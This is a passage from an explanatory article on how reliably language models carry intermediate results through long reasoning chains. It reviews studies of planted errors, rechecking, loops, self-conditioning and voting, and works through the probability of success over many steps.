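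Recovery often began with a phrase such as "Wait, no". About 15% of sentences in ordinary chains expressed doubt, a share that rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues instead paraphrased the chain, which removed much of the hedging, the share fell to about 7% and the models gave more wrong answers. But adding the word "Wait" after a wrong step raised the recovery rate on the logic problems by less than one percentage point, perhaps because the rate was already so high.

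Correcting an error also takes extra text. Adding a wrong step made the chain 9–32% longer in eight of nine models. In the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the chain grew to almost five times its length whether the added step was wrong or correct, so the error wasn't the cause.

These high recovery rates come from isolated errors in problems the models could solve. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested a harder case by taking a correct conclusion, shifting its result by 1 or 10, and using it as the first step of a new chain. Such errors could substantially reduce accuracy. A wrong number that follows from an otherwise sound solution may be harder to reject than an isolated wrong step.

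In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed a number in the last sentence of the chain of thought on grade-school mathematics problems, which left the model little room to correct the error. In English, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the changed number as its answer 56% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter version did so 12% of the time. In the ten other languages tested, the larger version gave the changed number 40–61% of the time. The arithmetic was the same, so the difference between languages must come from how well the model works in each one.

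Qwen3-32B copied the planted number only 2% of the time in English. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it had seen the problems during training. But its accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when they removed the last third of the chain, which shouldn't have happened if it had memorised the answers. The correct result may also have appeared earlier in that last third, and the model may have used this copy, much as GPT-OSS-20B did when two copies disagreed. The planted number still lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 22 points, so most of the newly wrong answers did not match the planted number.

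### A counter kept for 400 steps

In all these experiments, the model could work the number out again from the question. A running count is much harder to recover, because the model would have to go back and count everything so far. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tests a running count with a ledger of 400 records. Each record contains a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. For each record, the model writes a line with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, the model must instead write the count and report a duplicate. The model's lines, including any mistakes, stay in its context.

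Serval separately scored how well the model kept the counter, processed the current record (the code and the sum), and recognised duplicates. It used the random string only to check that the model was still reading its input. The main tests used Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, in 20 runs with different records. Serval repeated the basic experiment on a second machine.

Without any interference, the counter was right in all 8,000 steps on both machines. Once a run had passed step 100, Serval raised the counter in the model's latest line by 10, put the altered line into the context, and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the counter was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model was evidently adding 1 to the last number in its context, or continuing the pattern in some equivalent way.

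In a parallel set of 20 runs, Serval placed a reminder of the last correct count before every later record. The counter returned to the true value in every run, usually after one step and always within two. The model used the reminder even though the old wrong value was still in the context.

The counter was also easy to disrupt without changing it. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines. On one of them, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had a wrong count. Processing of the current record was affected much less. On that same machine, its error rate was 0.58% with the irrelevant text and 0.77% without it. The results from the other machine can't rule out an increase of about 60% in an already very low error rate. A list of the codes seen so far helped the model recognise duplicates, but it also made the counter fail in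 every run, typically by step 18.

Serval then tested whether reminders could protect the counter from the irrelevant text, over 200 steps:

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counter error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |
| Correct count before every record | 0 of 20 |

A single reminder after the first error was much less dependable. Of the 15 runs that had an error, the counter recovered and stayed right in four, recovered but later failed again in five, and never recovered in five. In the remaining run, the error came too late to judge. For a system that stores results outside the model, this suggests supplying the number again just before each use, though Serval didn't test how often a reminder is needed.

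Duplicate recognition failed in a different way. The chance of a first error rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. The extra errors came partly from longer gaps between repeats. The model missed 20 of 80 codes that returned after 150 steps, but it got no worse at spotting codes repeated after 5 or 40. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half, up from once in the first. If something similar happens in long chains of thought, a model might recompute an old result because it fails to find it, or reuse a number that belongs to a different calculation.

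The main weakness of the study is that these results come from one compressed 8-billion-parameter model that wrote no chain of thought. A reasoning model might check the count or keep a better record. The task is also unusual because the instructions ask the model to continue the counter and each update adds only 1. Serval warns against applying the result to harder arithmetic, and other researchers have found that running sums do become less accurate over long tasks. The reminders also came from a program that always had the correct count, and a real system may not have such a program.

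### The risks of copying and recalculating

Reusing Friday's number on Saturday makes the two agree, whether or not Friday's is right. Recalculating can correct an error or introduce one. These two effects cancel out on average if the model is equally accurate each time and recalculates without looking at Friday's number, as in the example of one result used five times.

Recomputation becomes more valuable if the model compares the two numbers. Suppose each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Both are then right in 81% of runs, and exactly one is right in 18%. If the model then picks the right one with probability *r*, Saturday's number is right with probability

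$$0.81 + 0.18\,r$$

At *r* = 0.5, which is no better than guessing, this is still 90%, and at *r* = 0.9 it is 97.2%. The open corrections in reasoning models are therefore more useful than silent recoveries. They can also lead the model to fix Friday's takings, whereas a silent recovery leaves the wrong number in the text for later steps to copy.

Experiments with planted errors measure only the benefit of recomputing, because the planted number is always wrong and a model that treated every number as wrong would score well. Measuring the harm requires leaving correct numbers in place and counting how often the model replaces them with wrong ones. Von Recum and colleagues came close to this when they inserted a correct step written by another model. In their example, a 14-billion-parameter model responded with "Wait", checked the step and accepted it. Accuracy after such steps was generally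 as high as after the other insertions, so checking a correct step did little harm on problems the models could already solve.

This may not hold for harder sub-steps, where the model's own recalculation is more likely to be wrong. Copying the written number is then the better choice if it came from a calculator, but a model that copies because its own recalculation is likely to be wrong would also copy a wrong number from an unreliable source.

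## What happens when a model derives the same result again

The base-16 number 66666 has 19 digits in binary. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so a shortcut is to multiply 5 by 4, but the result, 20, is one too many. The first 6 is 0110 in binary, and it contributes only three digits because the leading zero is dropped. The decimal value, 419,430, confirms the count of 19 because it lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288).

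Bogdan and colleagues published the chain of thought that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote for this problem. The model used the shortcut and got 20. It then mentioned that a leading zero might matter and converted the number to decimal as a cross-check, which gave 419,430 and therefore an answer of 19. It noted the discrepancy and wrote that it must have made a mistake somewhere. It repeated the conversion with the same five products and the same running totals, and got 419,430 again. It didn't suggest that the shortcut had counted leading zeros until after this second conversion. It then went back and forth between 20 and 19 for several more sentences before settling on 19.

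The first conversion exposed the mistake in the shortcut because it reached the digit count by a different method. The second conversion could only have caught a slip in the first, which was still in the context, so the model may have copied every number from it. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to the line containing the first 419,430. This markedly affected the sentence that began the recheck and the one that accepted its result. The model's approval therefore depended on the earlier number, as it would in any comparison, but the result doesn't show whether the model multiplied again.

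A relevant clue did not always lead the model to the correct answer. In one alternative continuation, the model wrote the first 6 as 0110, including the leading zero, but still got the wrong answer.

### How often models rework a result

Estimates of repetition range from about 1% of the text to over 90%, because researchers count different things. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the strictest count in *ARBOR*, tracking the intermediate results in 11,718 reasoning chains by Qwen3-8B. The tasks were logic puzzles about houses and their owners, the game of making 24 from four numbers, and planning problems such as stacking blocks. A language model translated every step into a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" counted as the same result.

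In 59% of the chains, the model derived a result again after working on something else. In 82%, it rechecked a result it had already checked, although nothing the result depended on had changed. Rederivation took up only 1.0% of the tokens, and rechecking 1.2%. The typical rederived result had first appeared 29 to 70 steps earlier, depending on the task, so the model was not simply repeating what it had just written. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the detection method flagged only 37% of all the repetitions that expert reviewers confirmed, while 64% of the flagged repetitions they examined were real.

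Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, measured how often models recheck intermediate results, including the first check of a result, which Li and colleagues don't count as repetition. They had GPT-5 label the steps that four reasoning models wrote on competition mathematics problems. Often a third or more of the steps were reflections, in which the model commented on its own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of the reflections rechecked an intermediate result, and most of the others revised the strategy. If a third of the steps are reflections, about one step in six is a recheck.

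*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) uses "rumination" for going back over an assumption the model has already examined. In one example, the problem asks how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. DeepSeek-R1 answered 3, then repeatedly reconsidered what "half that much" referred to and got 3 each time. GPT-4o labelled the stages of 400 DeepSeek-R1 reasoning chains, 100 from each of four tasks, and the researchers inspected the labels.

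Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination as the share of five-word sequences that occur more than once, and found that this share was higher for harder mathematics problems. Some of the rise may only reflect longer chains, since longer texts tend to repeat more phrases. Long and colleagues, however, found the highest share of reflective steps on the easier of their problem sets. The two results are compatible because the first study measured repeated wording and the second looked at the purpose of each step.

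The highest figures measure something else again. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut each chain after its first step, then after its second, and so on, and forced the model to answer immediately each time. If *k* is the smallest number of steps that gives the right answer and the full chain has *N*, its redundancy is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

The study ran four models three times each on 60 grade-school problems and 150 competition problems, and analysed the 1,880 chains that ended correctly. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across the eight combinations of model and problem set. In six of the eight, the first step alone was enough in at least half of the chains. On the hardest competition problems, redundancy was still between 46% and 85%.

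Zhai and colleagues say they measure which steps the model still needs, not which steps it wrote in vain, so these percentages don't mean that most of the text repeats earlier text. A model that can answer after one step of a 46-step chain may need hardly any written reasoning for that problem, and the other 45 steps may contain good work that it never repeats. The method also gives the model a new chance to answer at every cut and stops at the first success, so a lucky guess counts as enough reasoning. When GPT-4o mini was given the same partial chains instead, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%.

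### How often the second answer differs

A model that derives the same result again can get a very different answer. Marjanović and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1 counting the ways to seat eight people around a table when three of them want to sit together. In their excerpts, the model first treated the three as one block and got 120 × 6 = 720, which is correct. It then tried fixing one person's seat and got 2 × 120 = 240, which leaves out the arrangements where that person sits at one end of the trio. Eleven cycles of reasoning later, a similar attempt gave 240 again, and a further attempt gave 480, which is also wrong.

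Such reversals seem uncommon. Long and colleagues found that 85–95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result. In Li and colleagues' chains, a repeated check reversed the earlier verdict in 0.5% of cases on the logic puzzles, 0.8% on the game of 24 and 4.9% on the planning problems.

Complete answers are similarly stable. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the first and final answers matched in 95.78% of cases in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning chains on competition mathematics. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that, in most cases, fewer than 2% of later reflections corrected a wrong answer.

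A high rate of confirmation could mean that the earlier results were right or that the checks were useless. Evidence on which chains get extra work is more informative. Chang and colleagues found that the text after the answer first appeared made up 39.8% of the reasoning when the answer was right and 42.5% when it was wrong. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* reports a similar pattern at the start of a chain, where models wrote about as much after a right first step as after a wrong one, even though a wrong first step was usually followed by a wrong final answer. The amount of further work evidently had little to do with whether there was an error to find.

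In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested models on harder problems, where self-checks should have more errors to find. The tasks, such as finding the longest of the shortest paths, used networks of 8 to 160 points. The researchers split each chain of reasoning at words such as "wait", "but" and "so". Another language model then labelled the segments that checked earlier work and judged whether each had correctly identified an error. In most cases, fewer than 30% of the self-checks had correctly identified one. Most of the others restated earlier steps or added irrelevant material.

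Zhang and colleagues call this self-checking ineffective, but the 30% figure is an upper limit on the share of checks that found an error. It doesn't measure the share of errors that the checks found. If a quarter of a model's checks find a real mistake, checking is well worth the effort. To judge the checks fairly, we need to know what they do when the earlier result is wrong.

### What agreement is worth

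Suppose each derivation is right with probability 0.9, and two independent wrong answers match with probability 0.1. If the derivations are independent, both are right with probability 0.81, and both are wrong but identical with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two matching answers are therefore right with probability 0.81/0.811, or about 99.9%. If the second derivation copies the first, the answers always match, and the probability that they are right stays at 90%.

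Between these extremes, suppose the second derivation copies the first with probability *c* and is otherwise independent. Then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree}) = \frac{p\,[c+(1-c)p]}{p\,[c+(1-c)p]+(1-p)\,[c+(1-c)(1-p)m]}$$

| How often the second copies the first | Answers agree | Matching answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 81% | 99.9% |
| 10% of the time | 83% | 98.7% |
| Half the time | 91% | 94.4% |
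| Always | 100% | 90.0% |

If a model copies its earlier answer one time in ten instead of deriving it again, the chance that a matching answer is wrong rises from 0.12% to 1.3%. Coincidences between wrong answers matter less. Even if two independent wrong answers always matched, a matching answer would be wrong only 1.2% of the time.

The table also shows why frequent agreement does not establish that a model is accurate. Two independent derivations, each with 90% accuracy, would disagree 19% of the time. If a model's derivations disagree much less often than that, either it is more accurate than 90% or its second derivation depends on the first, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

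When two independent derivations disagree in this example, each answer has only about a 48% chance of being right, and in the remaining cases both are wrong. The model in the base-16 problem therefore needed a reason to prefer 19 to 20, and the leading zero provided one.

Li and colleagues' puzzles give some idea of how well real checks work, because software could test whether each step followed from earlier results. The model never checked 40–59% of the steps that didn't follow. When it did check one, the first check missed the error 49% of the time on the planning problems, 57% on the game of 24 and 89% on the logic puzzles.

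Suppose a result is right with probability 0.9 and a check always passes right results. After passing a check that also lets through 57% of wrong results, the result is right with probability

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.57} = 0.94$$

The same calculation gives 95% for the planning problems and 91% for the logic puzzles. In all three tasks, the checks were about as informative as a second derivation that copies the first at least half the time. The 90% starting point is an assumption, and many of these checks didn't rederive the result from scratch. Even so, these percentages are clearly far below the 99.9% that independent checks would give.

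The first derivation likely influences the second. *SVSR* (2026), which studies models that reason about images and text, compares two ways of checking an answer: solving the problem again, or assuming the answer is wrong and looking for a contradiction. Solving again gave more accurate verdicts overall but was strongly biased towards confirming the answer, which *SVSR* attributes to the earlier reasoning steps. Looking for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts. The higher overall accuracy of solving again is less impressive because a checker that approved everything would also score well whenever most of the answers were right.

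### Loops

Sometimes a model gets stuck repeating itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as a loop if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. They gave several open models problems from a hard high-school mathematics contest and sampled 20 responses per problem at each temperature. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, whose output it was trained on, looped in only 4%.

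Two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's reasoning chains show different kinds of repetition. In one problem, the letters A to L are grouped into six pairs, and each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word. The model correctly counted the possible pairings, then kept deriving that each word is a sorted pair, and finally repeated one statement about this without end. In the other problem, which was to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22, the model made progress. But several times it made the same mistake in the test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started again.

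In the second chain, the model repeatedly detected a problem, but deriving the result again reproduced the error. The results would have looked consistent to someone who saw only the repeated step.

Pipis and colleagues trace the first kind of loop to steps that are hard to learn. If a small model can't distinguish the right next step from many others, it spreads its probability across them. Repeating a known fact may then be the most probable option, and greedy decoding selects it every time. Raising the temperature largely eliminated the loops, but the smaller OpenThinker models still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues therefore regard raising the temperature as a stopgap.

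### What is lost when repetition is removed

Long and colleagues tested whether models can skip rechecks that are unlikely to correct anything. They built a collection of past rechecks, each labelled by whether it had corrected anything. When a model began a new recheck, their system looked up similar ones and, if those had rarely found errors, inserted a short instruction to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy. Some rechecks are therefore unnecessary, and past ones can help identify them. Because the system left other rechecks alone, the result doesn't show that a model could do without them all.

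Chang and colleagues changed the training instead. They penalised only the text after the final answer first appears, not checks made during the derivation. Responses became 52.8% shorter and accuracy rose by 16.3% for their 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 56.7% and 11.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Some of the improvement probably came from the reward for right answers, which was also part of the training. Shorter responses are also less likely to reach the limit of 8,192 tokens. Before the training, 23.2% of the smaller model's responses that reached it already contained the right answer.

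Li and colleagues estimate that removing exact repetition would have allowed only 2% of 441 unfinished chains to finish. Those chains had used far more of their tokens on lines of reasoning that could no longer lead to a solution than on exact repetition. The repeated derivations were also seldom needed later. On the game of 24, later steps built on the original result in 67% of cases and on the repeated one in 3%. On the logic puzzles, the figures were 52% and 19%.

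The case for keeping the checks is that rare corrections add up. Suppose a chain contains five rechecks and each has a 5% chance of correcting an error that would otherwise spoil the answer. Then 95% of the rechecks achieve nothing, but removing them all would spoil 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the answers. Marjanović and colleagues accept that moderate rumination may be a useful check, and object only to excessive rumination. Wrong answers also increased when von Recum and colleagues paraphrased their chains to remove much of the doubt, which fits the case for keeping the checks.

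Li and colleagues' data fit this view for repeated checks but not for repeated derivations. Among runs on the same problem, those with a redundant check had 0.48 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, while those in which the model derived a result again had 1.49 times the odds. These associations do not establish cause and effect. The model may check again because it has already found a correct solution, or return to the same facts because it is lost.

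The timing of a check probably matters more than whether it is a repetition. Chang and colleagues distinguish checks on intermediate steps from checks on a finished answer, and their penalty targets only the second kind. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhen and others in which removing redundant text from before the answer reduced accuracy. Continuing after the answer is also risky. Between 15% and 31% of the failed chains in Li and colleagues' three tasks had contained a complete, correct solution at some point before the model gave a different answer or ran out of tokens.

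## Whether errors on repeated steps are independent

Many of the calculations above assume that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The simplest estimate of how long a model can work without a mistake rests on the same assumption. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *pⁿ*. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length *H* at which half of all runs contain a mistake:

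$$p^{H} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to one half |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times longer, even though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps. They state that the formula assumes errors are independent, *p* is constant, and the model never corrects a mistake.

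If *p* varies, its average is not enough to predict success. Differences between runs make success on long tasks more likely than the formula predicts, and differences between steps make it less likely. For example, suppose half of all runs never go wrong and the other half have a 2% error rate at each step. The average accuracy is 99%, and 62% of runs get through 69 steps without a mistake. The success rate never drops below 50%, however long the task. If instead every run gets 68 of the 69 steps right and has a 31% chance of getting the remaining one right, the average accuracy is still 99%, but only 31% of runs succeed.

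### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn of a conversation, the user sends a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and writes the new total. If the first three words stand for 40, −15 and 62, the correct answers are 40, 25 and 87.

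The experiment tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first total right nearly every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the formula, an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result.

Comparing later turns with the first is a little misleading. The total starts at zero, so the first answer is the number in the dictionary. Every later turn needs a lookup and an addition, and the total tends to grow to three digits. Sinha and colleagues found that the models were much more accurate at either operation alone than at the two combined.

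Even a constant error rate makes the success rate fall over repeated steps, as Serval points out, so a falling success rate doesn't show that errors become more frequent. Sinha and colleagues therefore measured how often the model updated its previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. This accuracy also fell as the conversation went on, so the error rate did rise.

### Planted histories and self-conditioning

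The error rate could have risen because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of the totals wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the conversation was the same length.

Even with a completely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. This part of the decline comes from the length of the conversation, or perhaps from the larger totals. Accuracy fell further as the number of wrong totals in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

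Larger models were more accurate over long tasks, but earlier errors still affected them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all run without thinking, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Greater size would not prevent this, because larger models are better at finding the likely continuation.

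However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early. Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed from its first mistake, and until then the context contains no mistakes to condition on. Suppose a model has a 1% error rate until its first error and 5% after it. Over 100 steps, its chance of making no errors is 37%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, but the average number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5. Self-conditioning therefore hurts performance on tasks that can still succeed after a mistake, because it makes the model less reliable when it needs to recover.

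Self-conditioning is harder to recognise outside a controlled experiment. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published notes on failed agent runs and judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the success rate of code edits fell from 90.5% to 57.2% after a failed edit, but they caution that such figures are only observational. Differences in task difficulty could also produce this drop. If edits always succeeded on 78% of tasks and succeeded 57% of the time on the rest, the same drop would appear even if a failure had no effect on later edits. The planted histories avoid this problem because the researchers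 chose where to put the errors, regardless of how hard the task was.

### Thinking and shorter histories

When the Qwen3 models wrote a long chain of thought before each answer, earlier errors no longer made later ones more likely. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, so the training of reasoning models seems to matter. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards the right answer rather than the likely continuation, and the software removes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model starts its reasoning anew each turn.

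The chains of thought also did not refer back to the earlier totals. The user's words were still in the conversation, so the models were probably adding up the numbers again from the start. If so, thinking worked here because the models recalculated the total instead of reusing an earlier one. This protects a model from an earlier wrong total, but the amount of computation grows with every turn.

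In a single chain of thought, the earlier steps stay in the context, so this experiment doesn't show that a reasoning model would ignore a wrong product in Friday's line. Von Recum and colleagues tested this by planting errors inside chains, and the reasoning models they tested usually corrected them.

Sinha and colleagues also tried simpler remedies. Showing Gemma3-12B only the most recent turns reduced self-conditioning, and a shorter window kept the model accurate for longer. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total, but it would fail if a later step needed a result from much earlier. Telling models to check their previous total before each update helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled their context and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

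Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3-12B answer each turn several times without a chain of thought and took the majority answer, using about as many tokens in total as one chain of thought would have. Voting did slightly better than a single answer and much worse than one chain of thought. All the votes in a turn came from the same context, including any earlier mistakes, so whatever misled one sample could mislead the others. MAKER, which relied on voting for a million moves, left the reasoning from earlier steps out of each request.

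### Later measurements of long runs

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Under the formula, GPT-5's result would correspond to one error in about 9,750 steps, but a model that thinks before answering can also make errors and correct them.

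Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found that accuracy fell faster than the formula predicts, although some of their results come from older models. Solving each of their puzzles takes a sequence of moves that puts a set of items into a given order. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. If the error rate per move were constant, 78% at 10 moves would imply 47% (0.78³) at 30 and 29% (0.78⁵) at 50.

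They therefore let the error rate grow with each step. If it starts at ε and rises by *c* per step, the chance of *m* steps without an error is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-m\varepsilon - \tfrac{c\,m(m+1)}{2}\Big)$$

With ε = 2% and *c* = 0.1 percentage points, this reaches one half at 22 steps, compared with 34 at a constant 2%. Guo and colleagues tested twelve models, whose accuracy fell to one half at between 19 and 31 moves. They also found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. As in the example above, this doesn't affect the bound, which concerns only runs with no errors. However, puzzles with longer solutions are also harder to plan, so some of the decline may be unrelated to keeping track of the items.

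A more recent experiment, in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), required no planning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit code. The calculation has 64 rounds, each of which updates a set of four large numbers. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order and pass the right numbers from each call to the next. Computing one code takes 196 calls, and a single wrong digit at any point makes the code wrong.

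Of the 34 runs on one provider's service that produced a code, 21 (62%) were right. At 99% accuracy per call, the formula predicts a 14% success rate, so the model must have been more than 99% accurate per call in these runs. Another 71 runs on the same service never produced a code. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, but that would be too harsh because some were development runs that had been cut short.

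The failures were also unevenly spread over the calls. Nearly half of the 71 runs, or about a third of all 105, stopped within the first 24 calls. If the failure rate had been constant and 20% of all runs had succeeded, only about 18% would have stopped by then. The main cause Pai and Xian identify is the software around the model. Some services return the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn, while others discard it. Without that reasoning, the model usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. This is a shared cause because it affects every call in a run.

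It also seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' suggestion that discarding earlier reasoning may help. This may be because a running sum is easy to redo from the words in the conversation, while redoing MD5 would take dozens of rounds.

Another mistake kept turning up in the same place. In seven of the longer runs, the model skipped from round 39 to round 48, and none of those runs gave the right code. The eight missing rounds are the second half of a block of 16, which the model apparently treated as finished. Independent slips would have fallen in different places. If two runs on the same text both skip these rounds and make no other mistake, they will produce the same wrong code, and a reader comparing them would take the match as confirmation.

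### Sixteen correct answers in a row

Current models do very well on single questions, so tests of repeated success are now more informative. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right every time across a family.

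"Every time" means 16 correct answers, four tries at each of four questions, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% right on a single try. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every question, it would get all 16 right in

$$0.978^{16} \approx 70\%$$

of families. It actually did so in 92.4%. The other four leaders also beat the prediction, since 0.96¹⁶ is 52% and 0.98¹⁶ is 72%, while none of the five scored below 80.5%.

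The drop from 98% to 92% is much smaller than independent errors would have caused. The errors are concentrated in a few families. If Astra had answered each family either always right or always wrong, it would have scored 97.8% on both measures. Its actual score is about a fifth of the way from 97.8% to the score that independent errors would have produced. Some randomness remains, since all five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough.

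The same reasoning applies to agents that use tools. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports a substantial gap, for every model, between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. This gap is a sign that errors are scattered across attempts, because there would be no gap if each task either always succeeded or always failed.

Kelly and colleagues chose their questions to expose failures, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests. They included an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and only 3 of the 136 families test general arithmetic. The exam is still good evidence that errors cluster, though it is weak evidence about how often a current model would get 17 × 24 wrong.

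### Which errors voting removes

Voting helps only on questions where the model's most common answer is right, and average accuracy doesn't show how many questions are like that. The table compares three invented models that all get 90% of products right on a single try. For simplicity, each model has only one possible wrong answer per product, and every answer comes from a fresh conversation.

| How the errors are spread | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 101 right | Second answer wrong, if the first was |
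|---|---|---|---|
| Every product is right 90% of the time | 99.1% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| A quarter of products are right 60% of the time, the rest always | 92.1% | 99.5% | 40% |
| An eighth of products are right 20% of the time, the rest always | 88.2% | 87.5% | 80% |

For the last model, voting lowers accuracy from 90% to 87.5%, because wrong answers consistently outvote the occasional right answer to a difficult product.

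A tester who knows the right answers can measure the last column with only two runs per question. If the model, after an error on the first run, is wrong on the second about as often as it is overall, the errors are scattered across questions and voting should help a great deal. If a first error makes a second much more likely, the errors are concentrated in particular questions, and more runs on those questions will show whether the right answer is still the most common.

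Real models make both kinds of error. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) took 50 answers from Qwen3-8B to each question in six benchmarks and randomly split them into two halves. The questions the model often got wrong in one half were largely the same in the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 or higher on every benchmark. So each question has its own fairly stable error rate, which the model's average accuracy predicts poorly.

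Pai and Xian's experiment contains both kinds of error in a single task. In one version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic instead of software tools. It typically erred by subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³² from a large sum. It seldom made the same error in most of its attempts, so a vote among three attempts removed almost all of these errors. But the vote did not help runs in which the first copy skipped a round or passed on the wrong number. Those runs failed even when Pai and Xian corrected every arithmetic result.

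A split vote can also serve as a warning. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a comparison of six methods for making a model's output more reliable, in which voting and self-correction did not recover any accuracy and only held back doubtful records. This helps if a person can review those records, but it does not catch errors on which all the votes agree.

Varying a calculation guards against shared errors better than repeating it, and the self-correcting programs of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld take this approach. In a chain of thought, the model also needs to do the second calculation without seeing the first. Otherwise it can read the first answer and adjust its new working to match.

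## Whether a result can persist without being written

When a model answers that Saturday's audience was 350 without writing 408, the transcript can't show whether the network ever held 408. A value like this only has to last from one part of a prompt to another. Other results have to last from one turn of a conversation to the next, like the secret word the host picks in Hangman.

### Probes and patching

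For every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The network can use these states through attention when it processes later tokens, so a result could stay available inside the network without appearing in the text.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a value from a hidden state. Researchers run the model on thousands of problems, record the hidden state *h* at one token and one layer, and train the probe to name the correct digit. A linear probe picks

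$$\hat{d} = \arg\max_{d}\,(Wh + b)_d$$

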